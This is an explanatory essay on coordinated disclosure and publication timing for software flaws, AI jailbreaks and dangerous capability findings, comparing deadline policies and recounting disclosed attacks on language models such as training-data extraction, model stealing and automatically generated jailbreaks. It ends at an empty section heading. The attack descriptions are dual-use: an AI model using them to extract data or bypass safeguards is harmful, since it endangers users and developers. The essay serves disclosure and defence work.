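# Coordinated disclosure, embargoes and how long to delay publishing hazardous AI findings

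## What is being disclosed, and why timing changes the harm

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of privately telling the people who can fix a problem, then publishing at an agreed or announced time. It developed in software security, where researchers find flaws in products that one group makes and another uses. AI researchers have since adopted it for ways to bypass a model's safeguards and for evidence that a model can do something dangerous, though it fits the second case less well. In each case, the finder has to decide whom to tell first, what to leave out and how long to wait.

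In an invented case, an evaluator at a small testing group is probing a chat model that millions of people use. She finds a style of request that gets the model to give real help with a hazardous task that the developer trained it to refuse. Her paper contains the method, the success rate and samples of the output, and she could post it tonight.

If a researcher publishes a finding without first telling the developer, she gets the credit before anyone else can publish it. The developer learns of the problem when everyone else does and has to fix it quickly and in public. Attackers (here, anyone who wants the hazardous help) get a working method without having to find it themselves. Other researchers can check the result, try it on other models and start work on defences. Users learn about a flaw in a product they rely on but can do little about it, and the people whom the hazardous task would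 hurt may never have used the model. With ordinary software, by contrast, the person at risk often runs the flawed program and can install a fix or switch it off.

TechTarget's *vulnerability disclosure*, a reference entry on software vulnerabilities, describes a similar split. Software vendors want nothing public until a patch exists. Users want a quick patch, but if attacks come first, they would rather know about the vulnerability, as long as they can protect themselves another way. Researchers want a quick fix so that they can publish.

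### The options and the quarrel behind them

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, often including code that demonstrates the attack, and gives the vendor little or no warning. Under non-disclosure, everything stays private, sometimes by contract. Coordinated disclosure lies between the two. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a process in which the finder and vendor negotiate a date and publish together, usually withholding some technical detail, but the finder may publish in full if they cannot agree. Many finders set a deadline when they report the flaw, and for years the usual deadline was 90 days.

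Non-disclosure can also happen without the finder choosing it. According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), most bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports, let the company decide whether the details are ever published.

An embargo is a period during which everyone who knows of a finding agrees not to publish it. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* tre
 it as an informal agreement among peers, with a definite end date and no legal force. Participants may leave at any time, though doing so does some damage to their reputation. When the embargo ends, they may publish but are not required to.

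These arrangements came out of a long dispute. According to *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2001), researchers at first reported flaws quietly and CERT/CC published them only once a fix existed, so vendors felt no urgency and many flaws went unfixed for years. Some researchers responded by publishing everything, a practice that Scott Culp, then head of Microsoft's security response centre, attacked in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). In the compromise that followed, researchers give the vendor a head start but threaten to publish. Schneier accepts this in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, but only as long as the threat is real.

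### Three kinds of finding

How long a delay is useful depends on what will eventually make the finding harmless, which varies by type of finding.

A **software flaw** is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent. The hazard lasts until users install a fix, which can be well after the vendor releases one. This delay between release and installation is the patch gap. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes how widely the delay varies. A company that runs its software as an online service can often repair it quickly for most customers. Software on people's own machines stays vulnerable until the owners install the fix, and some embedded devices need new firmware or physical replacement, which may never happen.

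A **jailbreak** is an input that makes an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The developer can respond to one by retraining the model or adding a filter, and the change reaches everyone who uses the model through the developer's servers, without them installing anything. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, the developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation. The same applies to other flaws in a model's behaviour.

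One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so one company's fix removes only part of the hazard. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting system, that the finder must notify each company separately because recipients do not pass reports on by default. In the worst case, there is no suitable recipient. CERT/CC once published a notice that specially altered inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of fitting a neural network. The inventors of the algorithm do not run the affected products, and CERT/CC could not easily tell which products those were.

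A **capability finding** is evidence that a model can do something hazardous, or a method that brings out such an ability. A patch can't eliminate the capability everywhere, because a developer can strengthen the safeguards on its own model but another company's model may have the same ability. Publishing becomes less dangerous when defences improve, or when the capability spreads anyway, including to open-weight models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal loosely modelled on the software practice, therefore has finders report to a coordinator, who alerts "defenders" (government agencies, AI companies and others able to prepare countermeasures). In one of its examples, an open-source biological design tool improves enough to help with pathogen design, and governments track its progress and gradually build up countermeasures rather than patching the tool.

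Developers make a similar distinction. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, which describes an agreement the industry body's members signed in March 2025, classes jailbreaks as vulnerabilities and lists "capabilities of concern" separately.

A single paper can contain both kinds of finding, as the evaluator's does. Her style of request is a jailbreak, which the developer can probably fix. Her evidence that the model gives competent help once its safeguards are bypassed is a capability finding, and it will still be true after the fix. She could reasonably publish the two parts on different dates, or publish the capability result in outline and withhold the method until the developer has dealt with the jailbreak.

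### Marginal and total hazard

Marginal hazard is the extra expected harm from publishing a finding, compared with not publishing it. Total hazard is all the expected harm from the task, whatever its source. A decision about one paper depends mainly on marginal hazard, because that is the part the author controls.

Schneier's 2001 essay plots the danger from a flaw against time. The danger rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again as word spreads, and jumps when somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people use it. It falls after the patch, but never to zero, since many machines stay unpatched. He calls the area under the curve the "window of exposure". For the evaluator's paper, there are two such curves, one if she publishes and one if she keeps quiet. Marginal hazard is the area under the first minus the area under the second. There is some danger even if she keeps quiet,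 because others may find the same method. If publication makes the developer act sooner, danger can rise for a while and then drop below what it would have been had she kept quiet, so the marginal hazard could be negative.

The two quantities can diverge, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we measure harm by the number of times we expect someone to carry out the hazardous task with a model's help in the twelve months after each possible publication date.

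| Publication date | Incidents if she stays silent | Incidents if she publishes | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| In a year | 20 | 20.5 | 0.5 |

A paper published a year from now could do a sixth of the damage it would do today, even if the world is ten times as dangerous by then. If more people can get similar help elsewhere, the baseline risk is higher and the paper adds less to it. This fall in marginal hazard, as people fix problems or as others gain the same knowledge or capability, is called hazard decay. Better defences are a more welcome cause of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), discussing the release of open models, notes that they could keep marginal risk low even while models become more capable.

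The last column gives incidents because a percentage alone doesn't show how many incidents a paper adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the table, publishing now raises incidents by 150%. A paper that raised next year's 20 incidents by only 20% would do more harm, because it would add four.

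One difficulty with relying on an estimate of marginal risk is that a finder can easily get the baseline wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but notes that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines. "It's all out there already" is a claim about what attackers can actually do, and an author who wants to publish has an obvious motive to believe it.

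The other difficulty is that small increases in risk can add up without anyone noticing. This can happen when AI companies allow themselves to relax their safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones, a practice that Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor has had more deaths. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. If new models are always compared with the most dangerous ones already available, each can look nearly harmless.

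The harm from papers can accumulate in the same way. Ten papers that each add half an incident a year add five in total if their effects sum, which is more than the evaluator's paper would add if she posted it tonight. The total might be higher if the methods work better in combination. So the marginal figure seems the right guide for one author choosing a date, but a poor one for a conference or company writing a rule that hundreds of authors will follow.

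### Publishing too early and holding too long

Publishing too early gives attackers new information before anyone is ready for it. This mostly harms users and bystanders, and to a lesser degree the developer, who has to work in a rush. It hardly affects the finder. Culp's evidence was a run of computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, which he said reused published attack techniques, in some cases down to identical code and file names. This is good evidence that the worm writers used the publications, but weaker evidence that waiting for the patches would have helped. By Culp's own account, the patches had come out long before the worms, some of them a year earlier, and few people had installed them. Leaving out the ready-made attack code might have helped, and Schneier agreed with Culp on that point.

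Google Project Zero (2019), a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, thinks early publication poses little danger in its own work. Its reports typically describe only one of the several flaws an attack needs, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could usually have managed without the report. This reasoning does not apply well to the evaluator, because a jailbreak may need no further engineering. That makes it closer to the automatic tools Schneier worried about, which let anyone attack regardless of skill.

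Withholding a finding for too long leaves people exposed to a danger they don't know about. Project Zero's researchers let vendors set the timing for more than a decade before turning to deadlines. During that period, many fixes took over six months and some never came. Schneier argues that vendors have an economic incentive to stay silent, because a flaw hurts their customers much more than it hurts them. Secrecy also harms decisions other than patching, such as whether to buy a product. In 2001, the researcher Niels Ferguson found a weakness in an Intel video encryption system and withheld it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and prospective buyers could not judge who was right. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from building on the work. If the finding is about a capability, it also harms any defender nobody thought to tell.

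Long embargoes "do not necessarily reduce risk", because attackers may find the flaw for themselves, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the document with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

Disclosing a flaw too early tends to draw more blame than disclosing it too late. Anyone can trace a worm that contains a researcher's own code, but victims of a flaw that someone kept secret for a year may never learn that they could have been warned. Finders and developers who want to avoid criticism will therefore tend to err towards silence, even when silence does more harm.

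However, publishing too soon is irreversible, while a finder who has waited too long can still publish. This is a decent argument for some delay when the hazard is unclear, but a weak one for an open-ended delay, because the harm from waiting keeps growing. In an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway argues that AI models can find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and scale, and calls for much faster repair. A longer backlog of unrepaired flaws makes early publication more harmful, but secrecy also protects less when attackers have the same models.

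## Fixed deadlines for software flaws: the 90-day rule and its shortening

Under a disclosure deadline, whoever reports a software flaw to the vendor publishes the details on the date set in that report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. In November 2026, Google Project Zero and the AI company Anthropic announced within three days of each other that they were moving from the usual 90 days towards 30.

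### Why the date comes first

A fixed deadline prevents the vendor from prolonging secrecy by stalling. If the finder waits for a fix before publishing, the vendor controls the timing and often loses little by delaying. Project Zero's researchers gave up on that approach after a decade of slow fixes. With a 90-day deadline, nobody has to judge whether the vendor tried hard enough, and it is harder for a vendor that missed the date to call publication a punishment. This matters for Project Zero in particular, because it belongs to Google and reports flaws in the products of Google's competitors.

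The threat to publish has to be believable, so exceptions have to be rare. According to Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team has made five exceptions in twelve years, all on the public record. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of design flaws in computer processors, which the team kept private for 216 days. If a vendor replies that it will not fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes immediately, since the vendor has in effect said that the flaw is not a security problem. The team thinks vendors now assess its reports more carefully as a result.

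### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

The best-known academic evidence concerns the effect of publishing a flaw rather than of setting a deadline. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level once a flaw became public. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies.

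A hypothetical vendor with a 1% chance of releasing the patch on any given day would take about 69 days to reach an even chance of having released it. An effect of that size would raise the daily chance to 2.5% and shorten the time to about 27 days.

The study is a limited guide to deadlines today. The software flaws it covers date from the early 2000s, when vendors had much less practice at issuing updates. The flaws were also not randomly assigned to public or private disclosure, so the two groups may have differed in ways the model did not account for.

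*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, re-analyzed data that Arora and colleagues released. A simple plot of the data showed that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately disclosed ones. The post's explanation is that finders tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix the worst flaws first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that private disclosure made patches take 35% longer, or 63% in a revised model.

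That conclusion looks backwards. The model is a Cox regression, which estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a ratio above one normally means faster patches. In the same output, severe flaws and open-source products also have ratios above one, and Arora and colleagues found that both were patched sooner. On the normal reading, privately reported flaws were still fixed faster after the adjustment. The model fits the data poorly (an R-squared of 0.15, or 0.23 after revision, where 1 is a perfect fit), so it neither confirms the original study nor gives much reason to doubt it.

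Project Zero's own record is closer to the question, because every flaw in it carried a deadline. From February 2015 the team also allowed a 14-day grace period to vendors who promised a fix within it. Between then and July 2025, Google Project Zero tracked 1,927 flaws:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

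On day 90, 298 flaws were still open, and vendors fixed 80% of them during the two-week grace period. Some of this is a selection effect, since only vendors with a fix on the way got the grace period. But it is also what we would expect if vendors were planning their work around the deadline.

The record has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these flaws vendors would have fixed within 90 days without a deadline. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but the team chose those two examples. Given this evidence and how slow fixes were before deadlines, deadlines probably speed up fixes, though nobody has established by how much. None of the evidence comes from a general 30-day deadline.

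### From 45 days to 90, and down again

CERT/CC once held reports back until a fix existed, but in 2000 it switched to publishing 45 days after the initial report, with or without a patch. Project Zero chose 90 days when it started in 2014. Most of its later changes were about what happens near the deadline. It added a grace period after a vendor's monthly update was due two days after the deadline. In 2021 it adopted "90+30", under which a vendor that fixed a flaw within 90 days got 30 more days before publication, so that users could install the patch.

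On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its disclosure policy with one it calls "Full X", under which it will publish every flaw X days after reporting it, fixed or not (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). X is 90 for now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the grace period and the extra 30 days after a fix.

With AI models, someone else is more likely to find the same flaw while it is still secret, and an attacker can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days no longer hid much. The third reason is administrative. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed. A single date makes that agreement unnecessary, and both sides can automate the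 deadline.

For vendors that patch quickly, the new rule currently means a longer wait before publication. Under 90+30, Project Zero published a flaw 30 days after the patch, so one patched on day 20 was published on day 50. It now publishes that flaw on day 90. Full 90 is later than the old rule for anything patched before day 60 and earlier for anything patched after that, so slow vendors are the first to lose time. When X drops to 60, the crossover moves to day 30. Only at X = 30 does every vendor get less secrecy than before, or the same if the patch comes out on the day of the report.

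Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software using Claude. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish those of high and critical severity after 30 days and the rest after 45, down from 90 days for both. The maintainer of an open-source project may get 14 more days by showing progress. If a fix is unusually hard to deploy or requires a change to a technical standard, Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule with the vendor.

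Anthropic's policy is less clear about patched flaws. It sets publication at the deadline or the release of a patch, whichever comes first, but also says that Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, called these two clauses contradictory in the earlier version, which had a 90-day deadline and a 45-day wait. The clauses most naturally mean that Anthropic publishes an outline when the patch comes out and the full details a month later.

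OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline: "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." The company usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it in several situations, including when the vendor does not respond, has not acted with reasonable diligence or is unlikely to act at all. A vendor cannot tell from these conditions when OpenAI would publish.

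| | Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline if there is no fix | 60 days, then 30 from January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for others | None |
| Full details after a fix | On the same deadline | Generally 30 days after the patch | Usually when the vendor agrees |
| Extra time | Rare exceptions to prevent widespread harm | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | No set limit |
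| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, with 7 more possible | May publish without consent |
| Vendor does not reply | Publishes on the deadline | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days, publishes on the deadline | May publish or tell a government agency |

### One flaw, several publication dates

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw on 1 March 2027. No attacker is using the flaw, and the finder makes no special exception. The vendor either releases a patch on day 20 (21 March) or never releases one.

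| Rule | Patched on day 20 | Never patched |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's 45 days | By 15 April | 15 April |
| Project Zero's old 90+30 | 20 April | 30 May |
| Project Zero's Full 60 (the rule in force) | 30 April | 30 April |
| Project Zero's Full 30, if it already applied | 31 March | 31 March |
| Anthropic, high or critical severity | Outline from 21 March, full details on 20 April | 31 March, or 14 April with the extension |
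| Anthropic, if the flaw were less severe | Outline from 21 March, full details on 20 April | 15 April, or 29 April with the extension |
| OpenAI | When the vendor agrees | No fixed date |

Anthropic's rule rewards the vendor for patching by keeping the full details of the patched flaw private for 20 days longer than those of the unpatched one. Under Full 60 the publication date is the same either way, but the vendor still gains by patching early because its users then have 40 days to install the fix before the details come out, compared with 10 days under Full 30. The shorter period matters less if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, because users were then in danger from 21 March under all of these rules.

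### Whether severity should set the date

Anthropic gives severe flaws a shorter deadline, but Project Zero refuses to. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do to users but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may reasonably put off fixing a minor bug, but a low severity rating doesn't make the bug harder for attackers to find.

A flaw's severity has little effect on the best date to publish it. If a flaw is ten times as damaging, each day it stays secret and unfixed does ten times the harm, but so does publishing it before there is a fix. Project Zero therefore seems to have the better argument on the narrow question of when to publish.

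Severity matters for which flaws a vendor fixes first. A maintainer with thirty reports and time for ten should start with the worst ten, and having two different deadlines encourages this. Project Zero has less need for two deadlines because it reports only flaws of substantial severity, whereas Anthropic lists many of its published findings as medium or low severity.

The claim that severity has no effect on discovery also has a weak point. Attackers have more reason to look for a flaw that gives them control of a machine than for one that crashes a program, so they probably search more for severe flaws. The difference may shrink if AI models find flaws of every severity in bulk. Silvanovich gives no data on this, and it would be worth measuring.

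A practical objection to grading deadlines by severity is that it brings back the negotiation a fixed date was supposed to remove. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view, so a maintainer who argues a flaw down from high to medium gains 15 days. Many of these disagreements will be honest, since by Anthropic's own account, which Garrity cites, Claude rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did.

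### What vendors and maintainers object to

Before settling on its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried mainly that a sudden cut to the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. In the team's past reports, vendors failed to fix 298 of 1,927 flaws by day 90, and most of those escaped publication without a fix only because of the grace period. If vendors kept working at the same pace, Project Zero would now publish roughly one flaw in six before a fix was ready, and a larger share with deadlines of 60 and 30 days.

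Google Project Zero's older argument that its reports give attackers little practical help is harder to maintain now that the team says AI models have made attackers much faster. Silvanovich accepts that delaying publication still does some good in the short term. Her answer to vendors is to phase in the shorter deadline over more than a year to give them time to speed up.

Vendors also warned that a harsh deadline would distort their priorities, because staff would fix a flaw reported by Project Zero before a worse one with no deadline. The team had already heard that some vendors did this. Its earlier reply was that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to invest in fixing everything important and could go back to ranking flaws by impact. That works if a vendor can hire enough people, but otherwise it will just miss more deadlines. The gradual schedule doesn't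 really deal with this problem, although Anthropic's similar move at least means that some other reports will have similar deadlines.

The last objection was that vendors who can't meet a deadline may stop trying. A company that typically needs 80 days for a fix might try to reach 60, but treat 30 as hopeless and let the flaw be published. Project Zero hopes its schedule is "challenging but realistic". The share of flaws still unfixed at the deadline after the February 2027 step should give an early sign of whether it is.

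Open-source maintainers have a different problem, the number of reports they receive. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and as far as the company knew, maintainers had patched 629 of those flaws. Many maintainers are volunteers. Madhavapeddy (2026), who had recently handled several security problems in open-source software, wrote that AI agents could now build an attack from just the rumour of a bug, and asked what maintainers were supposed to do next.

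Anthropic concedes that shorter deadlines may increase the pressure on maintainers. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it promises to include a suggested patch where possible and to agree on a pace before sending one project a large batch of reports. It also offers eligible maintainers free scanning of their code and six months of free access to Claude. A suggested patch saves maintainers work, but they still have to check that it fixes the flaw and doesn't break anything else, and a 30-day limit leaves less time for that.

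OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025), it predicted that its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly, so it left its timelines open. It wrote this before the jump in AI-assisted discovery that Project Zero and Anthropic give as their reason for hurrying.

A more recent case gives some support to both views. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published in October 2026, describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. PHP's maintainers led the fixes, while security companies prepared protections ahead of disclosure. A strict 30-day deadline would have expired about halfway through this work, but the security company Wiz had found the same flaws independently, so they were not fully secret. Zorz (2026) reports in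 *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that OpenAI has since drawn a five-stage plan from the experience, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

### When the finder misses the deadline

Anthropic did not keep to its own 90-day limit. It keeps a public ledger of its reports and withholds each project's name until the disclosure window closes. In June 2026 Garrity counted ten findings on the ledger that were past the limit and still unpublished, with 168 more due to reach the limit within a month. He treated the following month as a test of whether Anthropic would follow through.

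In November Anthropic confirmed that it was still holding high- and critical-severity reports that had passed the deadline, but did not say how many. It announced that it would give the maintainers 30 more days and then publish the reports on its dashboard. For maintainers who heard on the day of the announcement, that period ends in mid-December 2026. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these reports had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

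Anthropic's policy does allow this, since the company only "aims" to meet its timelines and reserves the right to adjust them. Holding back may also have been kinder to struggling maintainers, and there is no public evidence on whether it led to any attacks. But maintainers have now seen a 90-day deadline pass without consequences, so they have less reason to believe that a 30-day deadline will be enforced. Project Zero, by contrast, had published 95 flaws without a patch by July 2025, which is unpleasant for everyone involved but leaves vendors in little doubt that it will enforce its deadlines.

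A deadline also does not limit how long a flaw waits to be reported. Anthropic's clock starts when it tells the maintainer, and its models find possible flaws much faster than people can check them. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic listed 37,966 candidates, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. It said many confirmed flaws were still unreported because it lacked the capacity to send the reports. The promise to go at a pace maintainers can sustain is sensible, but it makes this queue longer. A flaw could wait for months before its 30 days began, and the maintainer would not know about it during that time.

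Some reports may have no deadline. The new limits do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service, and Zorz notes that the company has not said which deadline those follow. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by early November, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside firms checking them. Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of these, so it is unclear how many fall outside the policy, but the number could be large.

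## Notifying AI developers before publishing a jailbreak or model flaw

When the flaw is in an AI model, the AI company is the vendor. A private warning could do a lot of good because the company can fix a model on its own servers for everyone at once, but many developers have no proper channel for jailbreak reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the best-developed channels, want more say over the publication of flaws in their own models than they give other companies whose flaws they report.

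### A procedure for the finder

The steps below combine what researchers have done before publishing with what developers ask for.

1. Check whether the finding is new. The method may already be public, but the developer may not know that it works on the current model.
2. Identify every affected developer. A light test on rival models shows where else the method works. Companies that host the model or build products on it may need a warning too.
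3. Choose a channel and read its terms before sending anything. A form for software flaws will often exclude jailbreaks, and some bounty programmes require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).
4. Send a report that the developer can reproduce, with the exact prompts, model version, date, settings, number of attempts and number of successes.
5. State the planned publication date and what the paper will reveal.
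6. Retest shortly before that date and tell the developer the result.

Notifying developers can involve a lot of correspondence when a finding affects several AI services. Anthropic asks anyone with such a finding to report it to each company separately in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025).

The developer's own form may be a poor guide to what a report should include. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for their FLARE-AI proposal. Developers said they need to know the model version and whether the finder used the website, the programming interface (API) or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has published or is about to, so the finder should volunteer the publication date. Some evidence, such as sexual images of children produced by a model, should never go into a report.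 Merely possessing or sending such images may be a crime, and the finder should go to the authorities that handle them.

Retesting takes more care than it does with ordinary software, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the evaluator's jailbreak works one time in ten and each attempt is independent. Even if the developer changes nothing, ten retests will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). She would need 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. She should also try a few rewordings, since a filter may catch only the exact prompt in her report.

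### How the practice formed

Researchers reported flaws to AI developers before chatbots were widely used. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers recovered a person's name, address and phone number from GPT-2, a model OpenAI had put online, and told OpenAI what they had found.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) showed that a computer could generate jailbreaks automatically and that some of them worked on several companies' models. Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. This gave the companies a chance to block particular strings, though anyone could use the published method to generate more. The paper's disclosure statement gives no waiting period. On its website, the researchers predicted that the exact strings they had printed would probably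 stop working after a while, and said it was still unclear how to solve the underlying problem.

A few months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they had recovered more than ten thousand pieces of ChatGPT's training data for about $200. According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one of them noticed odd output on 11 July, and on 31 July they worked out that it was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied.

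The team published the flaw 140 days after finding it and 90 days after telling OpenAI. In early August, before the team contacted OpenAI, other people had posted about the same odd behaviour, though they did not recognise the output as training data.

OpenAI's response stopped the attack, at least on its own service. SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked. In *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter for The Decoder tried it on OpenAI's API and got no leaked text. A version of the model on Microsoft's cloud still produced random text, although the reporter could not confirm that it came from the training data. A finder who retests only the developer's own website could miss problems that remain on other services.

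The third case went more smoothly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary customer could recover one layer of some OpenAI and Google models, for under $20 in the cheapest cases. According to the team's companion post of the same name (2024), they built a working version of the attack in November 2023. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and several popular ones that were not, because a variant of the attack might work there.

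OpenAI gave the team permission before they ran the attack on its models, and then confirmed that the attack had worked. The team deleted the data and agreed not to publish the sizes of two newer models. Google changed its API after the 90 days were up, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The changes made the attack much more expensive, but not impossible.

Most people who find a flaw can't expect this much cooperation. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so they presumably knew whom to call. The flaw was also in an optional API feature, which the companies could restrict without retraining a model. Both this team and Nasr's described their 90 days as standard, but that standard comes from software.

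### Recent practice, and papers that notified nobody

Some later waits have been shorter. Gu, in *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, describes notifying each affected provider in October 2024 and waiting 60 days, during which several made changes. *XOXO* (2025), a paper on AI coding assistants, reports a flaw in GitHub Copilot that GitHub appeared to have fixed when the researchers retested it. 0DIN's *Claude 4.5 Sonnet*, a scorecard from Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, lists 56 vulnerabilities with an average of 16 days to disclosure. It does not define "disclosure", which could mean telling the developer rather than the public.

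Other researchers have published without warning anyone. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) concerns products that third parties build on language models. The paper explains that there were too many of these third parties to notify, so it served as the warning itself and suggested a countermeasure. That is a fair reason for not contacting all of them, but the researchers could still have written to a few of the largest, or asked for help from CERT/CC, which regularly coordinates flaws that affect many vendors.

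A more common reason for not notifying developers is that the finding is already public. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) set an attacking model against leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and got harmful compliance in 4 of 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley told none of the companies, because the successful approaches were well known and the study had found no new technical flaw. That is probably right about the general approaches, but the paper withholds the exact prompts because they could help attackers. Prompts that sensitive are usually worth sending to the developer, which in this case would have taken little more than three emails.

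Notification is pointless only if it could not change what any recipient does. This can be true when the developer has already acknowledged the same flaw in the same model. If attackers are openly using a jailbreak, the developer still needs to know, but there is little reason to delay publication while it responds. A warning about an open-weight model can still help the developer with its next version and help companies that run the model add filters, so Nasr's team had good reason to write to the makers of open models.

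### Where the software model fits badly

An AI developer may block a reported attack without fixing the underlying weakness, whereas a software patch usually removes the mistake that made the attack possible. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Nasr's team explained that the vulnerability they found was the model's memorisation of its training data, and that their prompt was just one way to exploit it. A filter could easily stop the prompt, but the model would still contain the memorised data. A developer can therefore truthfully say it has fixed what the finder reported while a slightly different attack still works.

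A model may also have many jailbreaks besides the one reported. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the AI safety research organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing group FAR.AI, describe this problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Research by one of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. If hundreds remain, fixing one will hardly slow down an attacker who can find another, although it does stop people who can only copy a known jailbreak.

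Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because they are hard to fix and require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if Google is right about the deeper problem, it would still benefit from reports of jailbreaks that a filter can stop.

Variation between runs makes it harder to agree on whether a flaw exists. A developer who tries a prompt twice and gets two refusals may close the report. Having only a few runs can also mislead finders. Owiredu-Ashley held one conversation for each pairing of model and task, and warns that the success rates have no error estimate. The attacks succeeded on two of five tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and on one of five with each of the other two models, which is very weak evidence about which model is weaker.

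When a flaw affects several companies, no single publication date suits them all. One may be ready in a week while another never replies, and the first company's announcement of a fix could tip off people attacking the second. A finder can give them all the same date and ask those that finish early not to describe the flaw before then. However long the finder waits, model weights that people have already downloaded may still have the flaw, because nobody can recall them.

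### Are AI findings harder to patch?

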